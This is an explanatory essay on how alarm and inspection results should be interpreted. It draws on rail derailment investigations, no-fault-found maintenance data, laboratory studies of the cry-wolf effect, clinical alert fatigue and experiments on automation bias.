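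Even an accurate reading goes out of date. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada cites a review of 47 derailments from burnt-out bearings between 1992 and 1996. In 22 of them, the train had passed a working detector without an alarm less than five miles earlier, a distance it would cover in under seven minutes at 45 mph. Some main routes had detectors 25 to 30 miles apart, a spacing that dated from an older type of bearing that could run hot for longer before it failed. The review shows that a bearing can go from no alarm to failure well within the distance between two detectors, but it covers only trains that derailed, so it cannot show what share of hot bearings the detectors caught. The measurement itself can also lag, as at Salem, where the bearing was on fire before its outer surface became very hot.

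A sensor stuck at normal gives a clean reading even when the machine is faulty, and so can a screen that keeps displaying the last value after the connection drops. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the compressor's sensors are stuck at normal. With 80% coverage, this raises the probability of a fault after one warning and a clean reading only slightly, from 3.7% to 4.4%. With 99% coverage, it raises the probability about sixfold, from 0.2% to 1.1%. Checking that the sensors work therefore matters more when their coverage is higher. A crew can often check by changing the load and seeing whether the reading moves.

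The Federal Railroad Administration uses the term "non-revealing failures" for errors that could mislead someone who acts on a detector's report or on the absence of one. In a June 2023 supplement to its advisory, the agency asked railroads to look for such errors at every step, from installing a detector to passing on its results. For example, if an alert about a bearing gets lost on the way to the dispatcher, the bearing looks as healthy to the dispatcher as one that never set off an alert.

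The assessor may also use the same readings that the gauges show. If the compressor's assessor has already included a normal temperature reading in its risk score, an operator who then checks that temperature learns nothing new, because the assessor issued its warning despite the reading. The probability of a fault stays at 15.4%, provided that the assessor weighted the reading correctly. To revise that probability, the operator needs a measurement that the assessor did not use.

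A clean reading can miss a fault that comes and goes. A loose connection that breaks contact 10% of the time will pass about nine in ten spot checks. Ten checks at unrelated moments would catch it about 65% of the time. But if it breaks contact only when the machine shakes, checks made while the machine is still won't find it, however many there are.

### "No fault found"

Intermittent faults are so common that maintenance engineers have a name for the result, "no fault found". *A research study of no fault found in the Royal Air Force* (Hockley and Lacey, 2017) defines the term as a fault that engineers cannot replicate, or for which they cannot identify a cause that would have produced the reported symptoms. This definition leaves open whether a fault exists.

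At British Airways, 38% of workshop checks on electronic units removed for apparent defects found no fault, at a cost of £34 million a year. Thai Airways put its own rate at more than 50%. The airlines gave these figures at a meeting in September 1995, according to the aviation journalist Terence Hardeman. The figures are old, but later ones are not always better founded. Most US military maintenance staff surveyed about how often they found no fault gave estimates instead of data, according to *Taking Aim at Hard-to-Hit, Intermittent Wiring Faults with Improved Test Equipment*, an article from the American manufacturing consortium NCMS.

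Many units that pass are sound. An airline mechanic with an aircraft due to leave may replace two units to fix one problem, a practice Aviation Today (2005) described as "surrounding" a failure. One of the two will probably then pass its workshop test. Hockley and Lacey interviewed more than 70 RAF maintenance staff across seven aircraft fleets and heard that crews often replaced several units to get an aircraft back into service quickly. When spares were short, some replaced whichever units they had spares for.

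A rate of 38% cannot by itself separate sound units from missed faults. If a workshop test never fails a sound unit, then

share with no fault found = 1 − (share of removed units that are faulty × coverage of the test)

If the test were perfect, the 38% of removed units that passed it would all be sound. If every removed unit were faulty, the test would have missed 38% of the faults. If the test caught 80% of faults, about 78% of the removed units would be faulty, and about 41% of those that passed would have a fault it had missed. An airline that put all the units that passed back into service would then be returning many faulty ones to its aircraft.

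Better tests have sometimes found faults that earlier tests missed. Kimseng, Hoit and colleagues (1999), in *Physics-of-Failure Assessment of a Cruise Control Module*, studied a car part that had drawn complaints for five years. Owners reported that the cruise control would not engage, or that the car accelerated past the set speed. The problems were intermittent, and more than 96% of the modules returned to the manufacturer as failed had no fault that its bench tests could detect. Kimseng and colleagues concluded that those tests did not represent conditions in a car, and described a way to provoke and analyse the intermittent failures. If most of the returned modules really were faulty, the bench tests caught only a few per cent of the faulty ones, and a pass was almost no evidence that a module worked.

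RAF staff told Hockley and Lacey that ground tests often failed to reproduce an aircraft fault because they lacked flight conditions such as vibration, temperature and altitude. In one case, testing in an environmental chamber revealed problems that the normal workshop tests could not. NCMS's *Wiring Issues Solved at NSWC Crane* explains that standard test equipment is also not designed to catch momentary breaks in a circuit. Huby, Cockram and Baker report that a test designed for such breaks more than doubled the average time between repairs for one type of aircraft unit with a high no-fault-found rate. That suggests many of the earlier passes were wrong, though the three work for a company in the testing business and the result covers only that type of unit.

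The RAF study also found that records understate the problem. Some engineers were reluctant to admit finding no fault, so they wrote "tested satis" (for "satisfactory") or replaced a part to show that they had done something. This hides repeated returns, which would be the best way to identify a bad unit. Suppose a sound unit has a 5% chance of returning within a year and a faulty one has a 60% chance. In the 38% example with 80% coverage, a second return would raise the probability of a fault in a unit that had passed its test from 41% to 89%. One RAF workshop tracked returns in its own database and was able to identify and quarantine these "rogue units".

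### Inspections that lean towards "no defect"

The 2017 track study measured how often real inspections miss defects. In each of two field tests, in Virginia and Texas, four government inspectors took turns riding the track in a road vehicle fitted with rail wheels, pressing a button wherever they saw deterioration. A second vehicle measured the track's geometry automatically, and experienced editors removed any of its reports they judged to be false alarms. An independent consultant determined the track's true condition, mostly by inspecting it on foot.

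The first two columns of figures come from the study, and the likelihood ratios follow from them.

| | Defects missed | False alarm rate | Ratio for a reported defect | Ratio for a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system with editors | 66% | 0.7% | 49 | 0.66 |
| Track inspectors | 57% | 8% | 5.4 | 0.62 |

Both methods were strongly biased towards reporting "no defect". A defect report from the automated system was strong evidence of a defect, but a clean result from either method was only weak evidence that there was none. After one warning about the compressor, a clean result with similar ratios would lower the probability of a fault only from 15.4% to 10% or 11%.

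The Federal Railroad Administration refused to call the misses human error. Defects are rare and false alarms delay trains, so inspectors and editors have reason to report a defect only when they are fairly sure. The editors may have had training that penalised false alarms in particular, though the study did not examine the railroads' policies. The study found no sign that the editing worked as a second look at the track. The editors saw only the machine's data, so they could reject a report but could not find a defect that the machine had missed.

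The miss rates probably overstate the danger somewhat, because they average over several categories of defect, including moderate wear that experts might disagree about reporting. The automated system did better on safety-critical defects in track geometry, which it was built to find. The tests also kept the inspectors in their vehicle, though they would normally get out to examine a suspicious spot. Getting out would mainly have reduced their false alarms, because an inspector who notices nothing from the vehicle has no reason to stop.

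### Warner Robins, July 2022

On 10 July 2022, a Norfolk Southern freight train left Chattanooga, Tennessee, for Macon, Georgia. On the way, trackside detectors sent the railroad's monitoring desk a series of warnings about one overheated bearing. The dispatcher passed the third warning to the crew, who stopped and inspected the car. They found that grease had sprayed onto the next car back, a sign that the bearing was leaking and defective.

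The crew therefore had an inspection that supported the warning. They were told to carry on and "keep an eye" on the axle over the next couple of detectors. The train ran about 75 miles to Macon, passing more detectors without another alert. There the railroad moved the car to another train without repairing it or having a mechanic look at it. Meanwhile, the railroad's computer system had emailed dispatchers that the bearing was bad enough to condemn, but that the repair could wait until the railroad next switched the car if someone judged it safe to move.

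The second train left Macon on 12 July. After about 15 miles, the first detector in Warner Robins measured the bearing at 263°F above the air temperature. The crew received the alarm but said they had no time to react. A police car's camera filmed the rail car being dragged over a level crossing with one set of wheels off the rails, seconds before the train derailed.

The lack of alerts on the way to Macon showed that the bearing was not hot enough to trigger one when it passed the detectors, but not that it had stopped leaking. All the detectors measured heat, and a defective bearing can run cool for a long time, so they could all miss the same defect. Suppose a leaking bearing had a 50% chance of getting through that stretch without an alert and a sound one had a 99% chance. The lack of alerts would then roughly halve the odds of a defect. If the warnings and the grease had put those odds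 at 20 to 1, they would still have been about 10 to 1 at Macon, a probability of 91%.

### Sandusky, October 2022

Three months later another Norfolk Southern train derailed after an inspection that really did find nothing. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2022-1777* (2025), a detector in Ohio flagged a possible hot bearing at 1:59 pm on 8 October 2022. The bearing was on the train's sixth vehicle, an old locomotive that the train was towing. The dispatcher told the crew to stop. The conductor saw a cloud of smoke or steam near one of the locomotive's wheels and noticed an odd smell.

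The crew asked for a mechanic, and the railroad sent a locomotive electrician, who arrived at about 3:30 pm. By then most hot parts would have had time to cool. He could see nothing wrong, but said he was not a machinist and did not know what the locomotive would do if it moved. He and the crew both wanted to leave it behind. The chief dispatcher decided against this, and the train set off at 4:07 pm.

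A locomotive wheel came off the rails after about a mile and a half, and the crew didn't notice. At 4:19 pm the train reached a set of points, where the locomotive and 20 cars derailed. Some cars fell from a bridge onto the street below, and one spilled paraffin wax.

Early accounts, including the 2023 advisory, blamed a burnt bearing. The final report found that the axle had broken beside the bearing after a fatigue crack spread through 85% of its cross-section. An inspector beside the track would have had great difficulty seeing the crack because the locomotive's frame and wheel assembly left almost no room to look. Even a normal workshop inspection would probably have missed it, and the owner's periodic inspection four days earlier had found no defects. Finding it would probably have taken X-rays or magnetic particle testing, which uses a magnetic field to reveal cracks.

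The electrician's inspection therefore had almost no coverage of the actual fault, and its likelihood ratio was close to 1. Because of the delay, it also had poor coverage of an overheated bearing. The conductor inspected the parts while they were still hot, and the result supported the alarm. A later clean inspection of cold parts gave the dispatcher little reason to discount the smoke, which would have cleared by then with or without a fault.

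Investigators report on trains that derail, so neither case shows how often a train continues safely after an alarm and a clean inspection. At Sandusky, though, people at the scene had proposed leaving the locomotive behind, which did not depend on finding the fault. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that this could have prevented the accident. Industry rules already required trains carrying that much hazardous cargo to slow down after an alarm that an inspection could not confirm.

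## How false alarms change operators' responses

An operator who finds nothing wrong after a warning has often had the same experience before. After enough false alarms, people tend to respond to new warnings slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) is a book on the subject.

Manzey and colleagues summarise two laboratory studies from 1995 that examined how unreliable alarms have to be before people respond differently. In the study by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton used alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants answered roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. About 10% answered every alarm in the 75% condition or none in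 the 25% condition, which is called extreme responding.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for an operator who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 30% of alarms are true. An operator who ignores them all makes the right decision 70% of the time. One who answers a random 30% of them is right 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time, and still misses 70% of the faults that set off an alarm.

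### Alarms in a simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues tested these patterns over a wider range, in four experiments with 256 students. Each student played a control-room operator at a chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light meant the system had classed a container as faulty. The student then had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass.

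The system's hit rate was always 80% and its false alarm rate 40%, so an alarm always had a likelihood ratio of 2. The experimenters changed only the share of containers that were really faulty, from 5% to 81%, which raised the predictive value of an alarm from 10% to 90%. Students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of the system's actual errors, so they knew how reliable their alarms were. A right decision earned two points, a wrong decision of either kind lost two, and each correct order of chemicals earned 1.5.

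In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 containers, students with the least reliable alarms answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were 70% or 90% reliable answered nearly all. The average response rates at lower reliabilities look a lot like probability matching, but few individual students behaved like the average.

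| Share of alarms that were true | Students who ignored at least 90% | Students who answered some | Students who answered at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the 10% condition, the one student who answered every alarm accounts for about half of the 16% average. The students in the middle column mostly answered more alarms than matching would predict. They answered 20% of alarms when 10% were true and 66% when half were true. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm and settled on a compromise.

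Distrust does not seem to explain who ignored the alarms. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) reported trust ratings from what appear to be the same 56 students, since the numbers of men and women and the average age are identical. Students tended to answer alarms more often when they estimated that more of them were true (a correlation of 0.65), and their stated trust did not explain that link. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were true and somewhat higher when only 10% were, perhaps because those alarms were predictable.

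### What happens when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 new students could open a display that always showed whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. No student ignored as many as 90% of the alarms, and in the two least reliable conditions only two of 32 students ignored more than half. Checking was the most common response at every predictive value up to 70%. Students obeyed most alarms without checking only in the 90% condition, and even there only about five of 16 did so nearly every time.

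Students made the right decision more often when fewer alarms were true, on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true compared with 82% when 70% were true, because they checked the unreliable alarms and accepted more of the reliable ones without checking. The checks also reduced how much work they did. In the three least reliable conditions, they placed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

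The third experiment, with 60 students, added a second measurement to each check and lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less often overall, but the pattern hardly changed. Three students ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

Extra work had a much larger effect than slower checks. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Students in the 10% condition now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Those in the 70% condition obeyed most alarms without checking. When 93% of silences were correct, students checked only about 9% of them, compared with about 40% in the second experiment.

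| Experiment | Could students check? | Other tasks | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true | Usual response when 70% were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | One | Ignore | Obey |
| 2 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | One | Check | Check |
| 3 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One | Check | Check |
| 4 | Yes | Two | Ignore | Obey |

A busy operator with a gauge may therefore behave much like one without a gauge. In the fourth experiment, however, participants still usually checked when 30% or 50% of alarms were true.

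Students in the 90% condition accepted a one-in-ten risk of reworking a good container, but those in the 10% condition of the second experiment would not accept a one-in-ten risk of passing a bad one, though both mistakes carried the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have made passing a bad container feel worse, or that people forgive themselves more easily for obeying a false alarm than for ignoring a true one.

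These findings come from experiments in which students clicked on containers. Answering an alarm took only one or two clicks, whereas shutting down a real machine takes work, so the experiments may overstate how readily people obey alarms. The check was also always accurate, unlike most real inspections.

### When it makes sense to ignore an alarm

If an operator can't check whether an alarm is true, and missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one, the best policy is to ignore every alarm when fewer than half are true and answer every alarm when more than half are. The students who ignored nearly every alarm were responding sensibly to the scoring rules, and had more time to order chemicals. The four who did this when half the alarms were true scored no worse on the alarm task as a result.

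Outside a laboratory, a missed fault and a needless stop rarely cost the same. The compressor's warnings are true 15.4% of the time, so stopping the machine is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than 5.5 times as much as a needless stop. Suppose a missed fault costs £20,000 and a needless stop £1,000. Over 10,000 occasions the assessor gives 585 warnings, of which 90 are true and 495 are false. An operator who ignores them all is right 85% of the time but loses £1.8 million on missed faults, whereas stopping for every warning loses £495,000 on needless stops.

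The percentage of correct decisions overstates how well ignoring alarms works, because every mistake is a missed real fault. In the West African airspace that Diack and colleagues studied, a controller who ignored all 315 conflict alerts would have been right 99.4% of the time but would have missed the only two genuine ones. A true alarm may look the same to the operator as a false one, so an operator who ignores alarms because they are usually false would ignore the true one too.

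Experience doesn't reliably correct such a rule. If the compressor's warnings come from separate occasions and are independent, there is a 19% chance that the next ten will all be false. The eleventh will still have a 15.4% chance of being true, but the operator will probably take it less seriously than the first. An operator who ignores a true warning may never learn that it was true, for example if the fault grows slowly and a maintenance crew replaces the part before it breaks.

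A check can make ignoring irrational even when most alarms are false. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral thesis, sets out a rule for checks that always reveal the truth. Ignoring an alarm costs, on average, the predictive value times the cost of a miss. Obeying it costs the probability that it is false times the cost of a needless response. Checking costs the same every time. The operator should therefore

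- ignore the alarm if the predictive value is below (cost of a check)/(cost of a miss)
- obey it if the predictive value is above 1 − (cost of a check)/(cost of a needless response)
- check it if the predictive value is between the two.

The second limit can fall below the first if checks are expensive, and then it never pays to check.

The rule gives a rough idea of whether students in the chemical-plant experiments checked too much. A mistake meant losing two points instead of winning two, a four-point difference. Students who mostly ignored their alarms completed an order about every 10 or 11 seconds, so they lost about 1.1 points of orders during an eight-second check. Checking was therefore worthwhile when between roughly 28% and 72% of alarms were true. Students who checked nearly every alarm were wasting effort when 10% were true, but were about right at 30%, 50% and 70%. In the experiment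 where a check took 14 seconds, students lost about two points of orders per check, so checking broke even only at 50%, and most of the checking they did lowered their scores.

### Repeated reminders in clinics

Medical staff may see thousands of alerts a year and take no action on many of them. A review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. People in the field usually blame "alert fatigue", a version of alarm fatigue for messages on a screen. Ancker and colleagues note that the term covers two ideas. One is overload, where clinicians get so many uninformative alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, where an alert loses its effect simply because people have seen it before.

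They tested both with the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records held about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning the clinician had already seen the same alert for the same patient that year.

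The overload explanation fitted the data better. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of their reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so workload alone did not explain why these clinicians accepted reminders less often. That seems to conflict with the fourth chemical-plant experiment, but a yearly count of visits is a crude measure of how busy a clinician is when an alert appears.

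Ancker and colleagues found little evidence of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of the six new reminders they followed, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and that fall was probably due to patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. However, six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier study they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

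If a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, the chance of overriding a later repeat for that patient was 88%, compared with 52% if the clinician had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Clinicians who had already rejected an alert evidently assumed that a repeat carried no new information. That is reasonable if nothing about the patient has changed, but dangerous if something has, because the repeat looks the same.

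Low acceptance may also be partly a cause of repeated reminders, because a reminder that a clinician turns down is likely to come back at the next visit. The records also did not show which alerts were correct, and many overrides are good decisions, so we cannot tell from the records how often fatigue harmed a patient.

Ancker and colleagues recommend cutting repeated alerts for the same patient. There is some evidence that removing irrelevant alerts helps. After one hospital did so, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. But if the removed alerts had made up half the total and pharmacists had overridden all of them, acceptance would have doubled even if no one had behaved differently. A better test would compare responses to the same useful alerts before and after the change.

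### Many false alarms without a cry-wolf effect

Some operators keep responding to true alarms even when many alarms are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 conflict alerts at US air traffic control centres. Forty-five percent were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that got no response, but controllers showed no sign of ignoring true alerts or responding to them later. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found no link between a centre's share of false alerts and how often aircraft came too close to each other.

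Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic on a radar display, and many had already noticed the problem. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to picture from the display, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts that sounded.

Unanswered alerts are hard to interpret because a controller who does nothing may be ignoring a danger, may have already dealt with it, or may have looked and found none. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisances, based partly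 on how long the alerts lasted and whether controllers responded.

The controllers' record also conflicts less with the laboratory results than it first appears to. Even where 58% of alerts were false, 42% were true, and Getty and colleagues found quick responses when as few as 39% of alarms were true. The study provides little evidence about systems whose alarms are true 10% of the time, let alone 0.6%, as in West Africa, where some controllers suppressed the alerts.

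False alarms can do harm even when people keep responding to true alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had an aid that announced all 40 real failures but also gave 32 false alarms. These students still reported 93% of the failures, compared with 96% for students with a perfect aid. But they also reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid. They tracked the target less accurately than the perfect-aid group even while the aid was silent, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge.

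Each group had only about eight students, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the false alarms took up the students' attention and led them to confirm faults that weren't there, and a count of ignored alarms would not measure either problem.

### How habits form

People's responses to an alarm system also change as they use it. Schuler and Yang (2023), in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 students fly a simulated drone for 100 short trials. An aid told them whether photographs contained a threat, and they could switch screens to check for themselves, which interrupted their steering. The aid's alarms were correct 70% of the time, and when it gave no alarm, it was correct 84% of the time. The students did not know these figures, but they saw their results after every trial.

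In the first quarter of the session, the students obeyed an average of 29% of alarms without checking. By the last quarter, that share had risen to 54%. About three quarters of the students ended up at one of two extremes. The number who obeyed more than 90% of alarms without checking rose from four to 16, while 15 obeyed fewer than 10% that way.

Schuler and Yang conclude that most operators eventually follow an aid or discard it. The claim about discarding needs qualifying, because the study counted students who checked every alarm as discarding the aid, even if they checked because it had sounded and then did exactly what it recommended. That group also did not grow significantly from its initial 19 members. Students did clearly shift towards obeying the aid without checking. With that shift, their scores at spotting threats stayed about level, but their steering improved.

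Schuler later ran a version with 125 students and five levels of reliability, and counted ignoring and checking separately. When only 18% of alarms were true, students went from ignoring 8% of them in the first quarter to ignoring 36% in the last, and from obeying 26% without checking to obeying 6%. When 67% were true, they went from obeying 34% without checking to obeying 54%, and hardly ever ignored one. Students shifted toward the response that the alarms' reliability favoured, but they were slow to give up checking. In the last quarter, those with the least reliable alarms still checked 59% of them, although Schuler estimated that checking lost too many steering points to ever be worthwhile.

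Schuler also pooled 22 earlier studies. For each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, people obeyed about seven percentage points more alarms without checking and checked about five points fewer. Obeying without checking became more common than checking when about 70% of alarms were true, though this threshold is approximate because the checking figures came from only three studies. As in the chemical plant, the smooth average could reflect a changing mix of people who almost always obey and people who almost never do, rather than gradual changes in each person's behavior.

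The drift matters for a plant because a crew's average is a poor guide to how the operator on shift will respond. If half of a crew obeys every warning and the other half checks every warning, knowing that the crew obeys 50% of warnings is little help in predicting what will happen tonight. Each operator's last 20 or so responses would be more useful. The students in the laboratory also got feedback within seconds. Operators who seldom learn whether a warning was true may well form habits that don't suit the warning's reliability.

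### Alarms that state how likely a fault is

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal for a score just over the threshold as for one far above it. Graded alarms, which researchers call likelihood alarms, show the difference, for example with amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Suppose the compressor's assessor sorted its 585 warnings as follows:

| | Fault | No fault | Share that are true |
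|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Amber | 30 | 450 | 6% |
| All warnings | 90 | 495 | 15% |

With graded warnings, the assessor detects the same faults and gives the same number of warnings as before, but an operator could stop the machine for a red warning and check the gauges for an amber one, instead of having to treat a 57% chance of a fault like a 6% chance. People who match probabilities have no basis for choosing which alarms to answer. In an experiment like the first one at the chemical plant, grading would give them one.

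The evidence that graded alarms help is encouraging but thin. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) compared two-level alarms with graded, four-level ones, shown on a screen or spoken, while participants steered a cursor. According to Schuler, the graded alarms helped only when steering was difficult. Wickens and Colcombe add that they improved performance on the task the alarm supported, but not on steering. The experiment had about 8,000 trials but only six students. Manzey and colleagues, citing a 2014 study by Wiczorek and Manzey, report that graded alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information.

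Other tests found less benefit from graded alerts. Schuler describes a 2017 radar simulation in which a graded display changed how readily people reported a target and where they looked, but did not make them better at telling targets from other objects. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a third alert level for student pilots. The pilots responded faster with graded alerts when flying was easy and slower when it was hard, roughly the reverse of what Sorkin's group had found.

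That cockpit display was a weak test of the idea, though, because its amber alerts were slightly more common for harmless passages than for conflicts. Separating out the amber cases also made red alerts only a little more informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 compared with 2.7 for the plain alert. The pilots had an extra signal to interpret and gained very little information from it. Before adding an amber level, a designer could use past records to work out how often each level would have been right, and leave amber out if operators should respond to both levels in the same way.

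## Why operators obey a false warning against good instruments

Besides ignoring true alarms, operators can act on false ones while accurate instruments show no fault. Psychologists call this a commission error, one of two types of error they group under automation bias. The operator complies with a wrong automated output, either without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it. The second type is an omission error, in which the operator relies on the automated system to report problems and misses one it did not report.

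Complacency means checking an automated system less often than it warrants, so it describes how people monitor rather than what they decide, which is the subject of automation bias. A complacent crew can go years without an error if the system happens to be right. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in 2010 and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

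Suppose the compressor's assessor falsely reports an overheating bearing, while a thermometer that everyone knows to be accurate shows a normal temperature. An operator who shuts the compressor down without checking the thermometer has been complacent. One who checks it and shuts the compressor down anyway has made the same commission error for a different reason, and would probably need a different remedy.

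### A false engine fire

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment on pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots were preparing, the experimenters reminded them that five indicators besides the central alerting display could show an engine fire. The central display then gave a false fire warning.

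Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. But in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Pilots also remembered evidence that had never been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that they justified the shutdown by describing several indicators that confirmed the fire. She calls this "phantom memory" and attributes it to people's tendency to see what they expect to see. But the pilots gave these accounts afterward, so the false memories may have formed while they were explaining their decision. Either way, an operator's memory that the gauges agreed with a warning is weak evidence that they did, and an investigator should look for recorded readings.

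Pilots in a simulator may have had more reason than usual to believe a fire message, since simulator sessions are full of staged emergencies. The experiment also had no group that faced the same situation without the automated message. Aviation Today describes another simulation that partly fills this gap, in which 25% of those using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically. These figures probably come from a 1992 experiment by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, in which the automated system and the traditional instruments disagreed about which of two engines was more badly damaged.

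Experience did not protect the pilots in the 1998 experiment. More experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

### The same events with and without an aid

A 1999 study had a control group, which the engine-fire experiment lacked. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong directive for another six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them the gauges and map were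 always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed, of the 6 events that the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, compared with 3% for students without it. (Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65% in one place, but its own average works out to 59%.) The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong directives overall, though individuals varied. Of the 39 students in this part of the analysis, one followed none and nine followed all six.

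The 3% makes the unaided group look slightly better than it was, because any response to those six events, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. On ordinary events, where the response had to be correct, the group scored only 82%. But the experimenters scored both groups the same way, so the gap between them is real.

The aid still improved the students' overall results. They gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on roughly 20% of events. It would also do net harm if a mistake made when it failed were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. Such mistakes could easily be that harmful in a plant, because a fault that the automation misses or misreports may be the kind that needs a person to catch it.

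### Not looking and not believing

The students obeyed the aid even though they underrated its accuracy. They estimated that its directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought it gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka interprets this the opposite way, as showing that students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the measure in her table is the estimated share of failures.

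Commission errors correlated more strongly with two other attitudes. Students made more of these errors if they felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task (0.66) or helped them respond more accurately (0.59). They answered after the flights, so students who had followed the aid throughout may just have been describing what they had done.

Skitka offered several explanations to Aviation Today. People take the easiest mental route, and following a directive is easier than scanning gauges. They also work less hard in groups, and may treat the computer as a group member. They may also defer to it as an authority smarter than they are. The magazine added that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt his own judgment before the computer's.

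Most of these explanations predict the same behaviour in a flight simulator. An operator who saves effort never looks at the gauge, but one who defers to authority might look and then disbelieve it. To separate these two explanations, Skitka gave people written scenarios that included both the warning and the gauge reading, so that everyone saw the reading.

In the first, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, for different combinations of computer reliability, gauge reliability and distance to the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally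 reliable they showed no significant preference. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't check, not because they discount what they find. The scenarios show that people can weigh a computer against a gauge fairly when they are given both readings and the reliability of each. But real operators seldom have reliability figures, and the students didn't have to fly an aircraft while deciding. The students also differed in ways the averages don't show. In the aircraft scenario, they fell into two clusters, one that followed the computer in about two thirds of choices and one that followed the gauges about as often.

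Later experiments suggest that failure to check the instruments explains only some of these errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attribute some commission errors to incomplete checking, and others to discounting contrary readings or looking at them without taking them in. This last failure resembles the pilots' phantom memories. So a record that an operator opened the right display does not prove that the operator registered what was on it.

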